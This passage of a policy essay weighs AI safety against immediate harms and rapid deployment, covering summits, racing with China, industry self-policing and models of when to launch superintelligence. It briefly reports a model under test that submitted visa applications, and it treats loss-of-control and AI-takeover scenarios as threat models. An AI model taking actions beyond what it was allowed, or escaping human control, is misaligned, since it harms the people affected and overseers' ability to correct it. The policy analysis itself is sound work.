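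Grunewald used a simple statistical model to estimate how search interest in existential risk affected search interest in other subjects. In most cases he could not distinguish the effect from zero. It seemed to moderately increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and to reduce interest in copyright by about as much. These estimates are weak evidence because they depend on no other event having affected both sets of searches, which is unlikely in a year as busy as 2023.

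In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work mainly on AI's present effects. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this money before the warnings.

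More recent commitments are larger. In October 2025, ten American foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative that covers subjects such as work, education and democracy. Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. The figures cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show which side has more funding, but funders clearly still support work on AI's present effects.

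The two sides also draw on different donors. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help people most per dollar. If it had never funded AI safety, it would probably have given much of that money to global health or a similar cause rather than to groups that investigate biased software. Charitable money is therefore a poor example of one AI priority taking resources from the other. Researchers' time may be a better example, because a graduate who takes a job testing models for dangerous abilities can't also audit benefit systems. Neither Swoboda and colleagues nor Loi and colleagues count how many people have made that choice.

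### Three summits and a renamed institute

Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle whether governments get distracted. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions and an agency has a fixed number of staff. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, where they write that the experiments count against the distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and official agendas.

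Governments have changed the name and the subject of their main AI summits since 2023.

| Summit | Official name | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Skills, inclusion, trustworthy AI, efficiency, science, access to AI resources, economic development |

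The Bletchley summit is the best evidence for the distraction claim. Of its four discussions about risk, three dealt with catastrophic dangers, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. More than 100 trade unions, charities and campaigners signed a letter saying that the summit had shut out the people most affected by AI. The British organisers had answered this kind of complaint in advance, writing that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or lost work, and that existing international talks and each country's own policies could address these problems better.

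The organisers had a point, because one country can regulate its own benefits offices but can't control a dangerous model released abroad. Environmental summits concentrate on climate change instead of litter for the same reason. But this argument holds only if governments take up the other harms elsewhere, and in Europe they did. According to CEPS, the president of the European Commission referred to the risk of extinction in a major speech in 2023, and the AI law that negotiators agreed that year still focused on systems in use.

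The Paris summit offers a rough test of whether concern about extinction had been keeping immediate harms off the agenda. If it had, those harms should have received more attention when the concern receded. They received a little more, as the programme had a separate place for work and about 60 countries signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. But President Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement.

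The New Delhi summit continued in the same direction, with one of its seven working groups dealing with safe and trustworthy AI and most of the others with spreading the technology and its benefits. Much of the attention that existential risk lost between 2023 and 2026 therefore went to rapid deployment. Campaigners against biased software and researchers worried about superintelligence may have been competing for a smaller share of attention.

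Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

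The institute made a real trade-off among immediate harms, giving fraud and child abuse more priority and bias less. Its work on losing control of AI continued under the new name, so the change doesn't fit the usual split between immediate and long-term harms. Later in 2025 the institute backed the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced systems under control, which Loi and colleagues cite as a sign of where money goes. Supporters of the argument about power could say that ministers decided what counted as serious and left out the people whom biased systems hurt. That is a fair reading, though national security seems to have shaped the new priorities more than any theory about superintelligence did.

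### Crowding out in the other direction

Advocates of long-term safety could make their own charge of distraction. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, he objected that it covered only the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. He was using the possible harms of other systems as a reason not to regulate the ones safety researchers feared most. His concern about holding back the industry was at least as prominent, so it is hard to say how much the objection about smaller models mattered.

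Brookings used the argument from limited resources in the same way when it welcomed the change of subject in Paris. This reasoning can always justify putting an urgent problem ahead of a distant one, because there will be urgent problems every year.

Some of the competition between immediate and long-term harms is unnecessary. In the *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that tackling AI's present problems could also help to prevent extinction. The public seems willing to support rules of either kind. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac did not ask whether those standards should test for discrimination or for dangerous abilities. An agency with one team of inspectors would have to decide which to test first.

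## The case for rapid deployment

People who could benefit from a product have to wait while inspectors check it for dangers, whichever danger they check for first. Supporters of rapid deployment think both sides of the distraction dispute underestimate how much those people lose by waiting.

They make four arguments, each of which can stand without the others:

- People die or stay poor while a helpful technology waits.
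- Engineers find and fix many faults only after people start using a product.
- A country or company that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful rival.
- Early rules rest on guesses and protect the companies that already dominate.

### From an online movement to the White House

The most radical supporters call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. Their movement began on Twitter in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Members see technological growth as good in itself and attempts to slow it as a danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

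The American government has adopted a milder version. In his speech at the Paris summit in February 2025, JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That July the administration published its AI Action Plan. The website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of their national security risks, so it left room for some early caution.

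By late 2026 the administration had supported both oversight of AI and a lack of restrictions on the industry. In June it proposed a system for vetting AI models, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry now missed Biden-style regulation. After the extinction warnings in September, President Trump called fears that a superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax (CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). He promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and predicted that AI could eventually make up as much as 25% of the American economy (Ma (2026), *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). Ten days later he announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews of their technology (AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed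 accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)).

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes rival camps behind these decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that regulation could slow development and reduce competition.

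### What people lose by waiting

About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 600,000 more deaths. Supporters of early caution ask governments to act on catastrophes that are themselves speculative, so they can't dismiss these deaths on that ground.

Dario Amodei, who also warns about AI's dangers, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay during that period would leave patients with medicine about ten years behind what they could have had.

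Some of the best recent evidence that AI could improve medical care comes from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which announces a study that *Science* published on 22 October. The company's system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that a component called an orchestrator runs a simulated panel of medical experts. The system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and which physical examination findings matter. It then orders tests, considers the results and revises its working diagnosis. Most medical AI systems instead receive all the information at once.

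Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money on tests scored 81% on the difficult cases.

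Both sets of cases were simulations. Nobody treated a patient on the system's advice, so the scores don't show whether it would save lives. The physicians also worked alone, but hospitals normally refer such puzzling cases to specialists. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

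The results are still impressive, and they support deploying this system quickly more than developing the next one quickly. On the difficult cases, the system is already 47 percentage points ahead of physicians who had references, and a perfect successor could add only another 17. Patients are now waiting mainly for the hospital study and for whatever approvals and training follow. That wait is a form of early caution that Microsoft has chosen to accept.

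### More ideas than laboratories can test

The pattern is similar in scientific research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research.

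But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left.

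These figures rest on the scientists' own estimates of the time they saved, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited participants through online panels. Google, which led the study with its subsidiary Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, sells AI. That makes the finding about bottlenecks more credible, because it is less favorable to AI than the reported time savings.

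OpenAI's research on its own users provides similar evidence. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, faster reading and writing may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks do not speed up too.

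In an interview for Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said he expected people to keep validating results even if models became very good, because clinical testing and repeating experiments were central to the scientific method. Robots can't yet do most of this work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

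Better models could still be useful even when the backlog of ideas is growing. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and one hypothesis in 20 is right. It makes about one discovery a year whether its list contains 100 ideas or 1,000. If a stronger model could pick out better ideas, so that one in ten was right, the laboratory would make two discoveries a year with the same equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that the choice of what to pursue should reflect how plausible an idea is, the resources it would take to pursue and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Codreanu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the waiting ideas, so nobody yet knows how good they are.

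### Slowing the frontier or slowing the spread

Slowing the frontier, which delays models more capable than any that exist today, is different from slowing the spread of existing models. A government can restrict the more capable models while helping hospitals and schools use current ones. Andreessen treats both kinds of delay as the same offence when he calls slowing AI murder.

Existing models could be used much more widely. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI for their work even once a month. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Some of the others have jobs that AI can't help with much, but the savings also rose steeply with education, income and seniority, which suggests that better training and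 access could spread them more widely.

The administration's 2025 Action Plan said that slow adoption, especially by large organisations, was holding back AI's benefits more than any shortage of models. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies the same.

Slowing frontier AI development would delay results more in some fields than in others. In mathematics and software, a computer can often check an answer soon after a model produces it, so holding back a stronger model could delay results by almost as long. A new drug, by contrast, might take ten years to reach patients, with one year to find the compound and nine to test it and get it approved. If AI cut the search to a month, patients would still wait nine years and a month. A two-year pause in frontier development wouldn't delay that drug if existing models could find it, but would delay it by up to two years if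 only the next generation could.

The opportunity cost argument is morally compelling mainly because of medicine, where trials and institutions seem to cause most of the current delay. Someone who wants to save lives soon therefore has more reason to fund laboratories and speed up trials than to oppose every limit on new models.

Encouraging the use of existing AI models while holding back stronger ones has limits. Over decades, the drugs that only stronger models could find might matter far more than those within reach today. Amodei's prediction concerns future systems, and holding those back would delay whatever they could do, even though he too expected experiments and clinical trials to slow them down. Frontier development also makes older abilities cheaper, which helps them reach poorer users. Revenue from existing products in turn funds stronger ones, so a government that encourages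 adoption may also speed up frontier development.

### Learning by use

Some faults show up only when real people use a product. Laboratory staff won't think of every question that millions of users will ask. They also can't observe in advance how people will change their behaviour once a system is common, as Gans argued about chatbots in education. On this view, a long delay before release means engineers start learning later about the faults that matter most.

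A recent American case shows how the process can work. According to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, and the incident prompted the first action by the administration's new AI task force (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Few rule-makers would have ranked stray visa applications as a major danger, but the mistake was small and visible, and officials could respond within weeks.

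People learn from using a system only if they record errors, trace them to the system and have the power to change it. Michigan's fraud program made false accusations for almost two years because people barely checked its decisions. A government that supports rapid deployment on the grounds that people learn from use therefore has a reason to require companies to report incidents.

Like Collingridge's remedy, learning by use can't deal with irreversible harm. If a model helps someone release a deadly pathogen, developers will learn that their safeguards were too weak, but too late to protect the people infected.

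Even for ordinary faults, the argument for learning by use fits a policy of spreading existing models widely and studying them for a while before releasing much stronger ones. It does not favour the fastest possible pace. Suppose it takes a year to see how a model affects pupils, and developers replace their models every six months. By the time teachers understand the first model, pupils will be using its second successor. Some lessons will carry over, but a more capable model can fail in new ways.

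### Racing a less careful rival

The administration's main argument for rapid deployment is rivalry with China. In the September post that Ma describes, Trump wrote that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he intended to keep it ahead. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of his AI task force, told Curi that whatever the differences within the administration, "we need to win".

The argument from international competition is serious because a government that slows its own companies has no direct control over those in other countries. If the leader stops and the runner-up continues, the same dangerous technology arrives a little later, from a developer that may take less care. A hostile state with the best AI could also use it against its neighbours or its own citizens. Even someone very worried about extinction can accept these points and want a cautious country to stay ahead.

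Competition with a rival justifies rapid deployment only if the rival is close enough for a delay to matter and is less careful than the leader. A country two years ahead could spend six months on testing and still lead. The leader also has to be able to prevent theft of its models. If spies can copy a new model's weights, racing to train it may speed up the rival as well, and better security would protect the lead more reliably than speed.

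Racing can also leave everyone worse off. Two laboratories might each want to spend six months testing a new model, but skip the tests because neither can see what the other is doing and each fears falling behind. If they then release their models on the same day, neither gains a lead and both models are untested. Each laboratory acted sensibly given what it feared, but both would have been better off with a trustworthy agreement to test. The rivalry argument therefore supports seeking an agreement that others will keep as much as it supports not slowing down alone.

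Some of the competing developers seem to agree. On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access inside the company, as part of a broader plan to slow AI development. Ma reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, and that Altman said the leading laboratories might be close to a pact. Trump rejected a slowdown a week later.

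By then customers had sued the companies, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would break antitrust law and reduce the value of their AI subscriptions. They had a point about competition, because leading companies that slow down together can also save money and protect their position. But the customers did not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A public rule can remove the legal risk of a private pact and bind companies that would have refused to join one.

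The prospects for an international agreement are harder to judge. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. A speech is weak evidence of restraint, since a country that is behind has an obvious reason to persuade the country ahead to slow down. But Xi's speech makes it harder to assume that China would refuse to negotiate, and American officials can find out whether it would only by asking for terms they could verify.

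### Early rules, guesses and incumbents

The remaining argument is that early rules may be bad ones. Kupor told Curi that the worst thing would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it that then had unintended consequences. He thought rigid legislation could become obsolete at once. In Paris, Vance questioned the motives behind some calls for regulation. He said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, the government should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. Paperwork that a large company can afford lawyers to handle might put a start-up out of business.

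In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the writer Michael Lind (2026) makes a broader case for relying on existing law. He argues that regulators are wrong to treat AI as a single technology. He sees it as a tool with specific uses in medicine, commerce, defence and other sectors, where existing laws, modified as needed, can deal with the dangers. This approach makes sense for a diagnostic system, because medical regulators already know how to judge a diagnosis. It works less well for a general model that can write software, give medical advice and break into networks, because each regulator would see only part of what the model can do.

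Lind cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as an ally. Khan did write that the authorities can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products, but in the passage Lind quotes she also wrote that "we can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Existing laws are also often enforced only after someone has been harmed. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but no court could award adequate compensation for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

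The worry about incumbents is a good argument against only some rules. Requiring every developer to have a licence would hurt small companies most, but a duty to test only the most expensive models would fall mainly on the incumbents. Similarly, the worry about guesswork counts against detailed rules that are hard to change, but much less against rules that expire or that a regulator can adjust.

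It also gives a government a reason to collect better information and share it. The administration has been slow to share what it has. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. It is harder to replace guesses with evidence if outsiders can't see how models are tested or trust the people testing them.

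For now, the administration relies mainly on companies to police themselves. In December 2026 it published deadlines for the six companies in the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

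Kupor and other officials think that audits and reports to company boards carry legal consequences as serious as those of ordinary government oversight, because companies that mislead investors can face penalties under securities law. But securities law protects investors, and many of the people a dangerous model might harm own no shares. Vance's suspicion of incumbents also applies to self-policing, since it lets six of the largest companies in the industry hire their own auditors and set their own minimum standards.

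## Models that weigh the cost of delay against the risk

Slowing AI down could lead to more deaths by delaying new treatments, and so could speeding it up, by making a catastrophe more likely. Several researchers have built mathematical models that compare these losses on a single scale. In one model, launching a superintelligence today is worthwhile at almost any risk of extinction below 97%, while in another a risk of 0.3% is already too high. A few assumptions account for most of this difference.

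### Launch now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for launching superintelligence fairly early, although his earlier work did much to make people worry about it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease will do so before long. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless someone finds a way to stop ageing.

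His simplest model counts only people alive today and offers a single choice, to launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

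(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If a launch had a 90% risk of killing everybody, for example, the average person could still expect 140 more years instead of 40.

### When to launch

People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate m0 of 1/40 (2.5%) a year before launch and at a rate m1 of 1/1,400 (about 0.07%) a year after a successful launch. The risk that a launch would kill everyone falls at a rate k, which measures safety productivity.

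Suppose the risk today is p. The gains and losses from waiting one more year are easiest to compare as shares of a 1,400-year life:

- The launch becomes safer, which is worth kp.
- People live one more ordinary year, which is worth 1/1,400, or m1.
- A share m0 of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life, so the loss is m0(1 − p).

Waiting is worthwhile while kp + m1 is greater than m0(1 − p). The two sides are equal when the risk has fallen to

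p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

and that is the moment to launch. If k is 0.25, p* is 0.0243 divided by 0.275, or about 9%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 7 years to fall that far. In the model, 16% of the people alive today die during the wait, but average life expectancy rises from 700 years to 1,080.

If k is only 0.01, p* is 69%. A starting risk of 50% is below that, so it is best to launch at once. A year of research would lower the risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and half of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch. Waiting therefore loses more than twice as much as it gains.

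| k | Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from a 50% risk | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None | 700 years |
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% | 8.7 years | 770 years |
| 0.10 | 10% | 19% | 9.5 years | 900 years |
| 0.25 | 22% | 9% | 6.9 years | 1,080 years |
| 1.00 | 63% | 2% | 3.0 years | 1,270 years |

The longest waits come at moderate rates of progress, because fast research is soon finished and very slow research gives people little reason to wait. With no progress at all, p* returns to 97%, and never launching is best only above that level.

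So under this model, the worse people are at making AI safe, the more risk they should accept. That advice assumes k is fixed, but governments can raise it by funding better research. In the table, raising k from 0.01 to 0.25 adds 380 years to the average life. If k stays at 0.01, no launch date adds any years. Even under a model that favours an early launch, people therefore have a strong reason to invest in safety first.

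### Pausing late

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very little. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

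In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly during the pause. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom doesn't think his analysis supports any particular policy on its own, partly because real pauses can go wrong. An early pause that seems pointless may make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. A temporary ban may become permanent. He presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

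### Assumptions that reverse the advice

The advice to launch at once changes easily under different assumptions. In the next table, the starting risk stays at 50% and k stays at 0.01, while other assumptions vary.

| Assumptions | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 69% | None |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 37% | 29 years |
| They discount by 3%, and life after launch is twice as good | 61% | None |
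| Success adds 20 years of life instead of 1,360 | 24% | 74 years |

At a 3% discount rate, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today and a 40-year life about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, so launching at a 50% risk of losing everything is a bad choice. If life after launch is also twice as good, the value of the longer life doubles and launching looks attractive again. Bostrom considers adjustments like these and finds that most delays remain modest when safety research makes reasonable progress.

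The assumption about life extension matters most. If success added only 20 years of life, the 97% in the simplest model would fall to 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has yet shown that people can stop ageing. Bostrom accepts that people would lose much less by waiting if someone did this without superintelligence.

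The model also overstates how many people die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Many people alive today are young and will die decades from now, but the model spreads their deaths evenly over time. At the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the model with k at 0.25 implies launching at a risk of about 3%, after eleven and a half years instead of seven. With k at 0.01, it implies launching only at a risk below about 40%, so a 50% risk would be too high.

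### Who counts, and who decides

The best launch date also differs from person to person. With k at 0.25 and a starting risk of 50%, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch after about two years, when the risk has fallen to 28%. Someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait more than eight years, until the risk has fallen to 6%. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

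In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that a decision of this size needs people's consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people think as the model assumes. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd and would not name even 1%. Even with a majority vote, people who can wait could deny the old and the ill their only chance of a cure.

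Haggstrom's main objection is that the model leaves out future generations. People also care whether humanity survives them, and they see everyone dying at once as worse than 8 billion ordinary deaths. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the wider view for later work. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom deflect criticism by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies.

It is legitimate to work out what one moral view implies, but leaving out future generations changes the answer. In the case where k is 0.01 and it is best to launch at once, waiting would already be better if all future generations together counted one and a half times as much as the people alive today.

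In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) judged delay only by its effect on existential risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay is then worthwhile as long as other existential risks add less than about one percentage point a year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add only about 0.0001% a year. New technologies such as synthetic biology could add much more, and a well-behaved superintelligence might protect people from them.

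If the risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, k is about 0.02. At that rate, launching is the best choice in Bostrom's basic model whenever the risk is below 54%, so the best time to launch is immediately. By McAleese's standard, delay is better unless other dangers are large. The same guesses about danger and progress lead to opposite advice because Bostrom's model counts deaths from ageing, while McAleese's counts the loss of humanity's future.

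### Growth against extinction

Economists usually treat faster growth, rather than longer life, as AI's main benefit. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks under what conditions rapid progress in AI should continue or stop. In the simple version that Markus Academy (2023) summarises from one of his talks, a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises people's consumption but adds to the probability of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by utility, the wellbeing people get from consumption.

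How long a planner should continue with AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that year then cancels the 10% gain.

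If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the planner stops after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If the AI is equally dangerous but extra consumption loses its value faster, with the standard measure of risk aversion at 2 instead of 1, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

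Jones also considers AI that lowers death rates. Bostrom, summarising the results, notes that this greatly increases the risk worth taking. Ten more healthy years may add a great deal to a rich person's life even when a tenth car would add little.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added safety progress during a pause and growth without AI to the model it extends. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had sometimes missed the best answer, and that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

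Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much less tolerance for risk. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. The paper compares two worlds. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions, and growth rises to 30% a year in their main example unless the AI has the wrong goals, in which case everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

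| Risk aversion | How extra consumption affects wellbeing | Highest one-off risk of extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | It can add without limit, and loses value slowly | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | Each doubling adds the same amount | 45% |
| 1.5 | Wellbeing has an upper limit | 0.28% |
| 2 | Wellbeing approaches its limit faster | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. Their text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but their results table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%. The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. At a 3% discount rate, losing everything after 196 years counts the same as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

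The 0.28% also depends on a less visible assumption about how far above subsistence people live today. With risk aversion at 1.5, the published results match a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, that would put subsistence at one dollar a year. People that far above subsistence already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could give them, so AI could add almost nothing. If people today consumed 50 times subsistence instead, the planner would accept a risk of about 9%.

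Bostrom's model differs most from Growiec and Prettner's in what happens without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that people die within decades, so they have little to lose. Growiec and Prettner assume that humanity survives and grows steadily richer, so extinction destroys far more. In Bostrom's model, superintelligence offers hundreds of extra years of life, while in Growiec and Prettner's it offers more goods to people who already have nearly all the wellbeing that goods can bring.

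Neither 97% nor 0.28% is a sound threshold for a government, because the 97% figure leaves out something most people value and the 0.28% figure changes about thirtyfold with the definition of subsistence. Growiec and Prettner's finding that it is worth spending a great deal to reduce the risk is more robust. It holds even with logarithmic utility, under which the planner would accept a 45% risk if it were unavoidable.

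### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

A government can't easily follow a rule such as launching at 9% risk, because nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Proposals for pacing AI tend to be simpler. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, suggested that each leading company should stay below a set monthly risk of existential catastrophe, such as 1%. It also estimated that if the leading companies stopped, a rival country would need about a year to catch up, which limits how long any delay can last.

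In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a regulator can guarantee limits on both risk and delay. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator allows a delay of up to 12 months and caps the monthly risk at about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total.

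Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's central value for research productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if companies devote all their computing power to safety. The work would therefore take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If productivity is less than 57% of Gan's central value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, because even 30 months of pure safety work would not be enough.

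Gan also describes a plan that can succeed. For a year, companies stop making their models more capable and use all their computing power for safety research. They then carry out the development they would have done at full speed, a year late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so this development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and they use the rest for more safety work. Their customers get nothing until development ends.

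| Lowest safety productivity the regulator can't rule out (central value = 1) | Can it guarantee both promises? | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety work first | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety work first | 4.1% |

If safety productivity is 0.69, the year-long plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case. The 13% loss is an average over five years, but the loss to customers is total in the first two. The estimate also excludes any deaths that better AI might have prevented during that time, which are the main harm of delay in Bostrom's model.

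The inputs are estimates based on judgment. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% starting risk, the 18 months and the year's lead. It also judged that strict safety reviews could reduce the risk to about 40%, and Gan derived his central value for safety productivity from that judgment. If the starting risk is lower, he lowers the ceiling in proportion, and the productivity thresholds stay the same. He also assumes that companies obey, that inspectors can measure the danger, and that the danger ends once the final model is complete.

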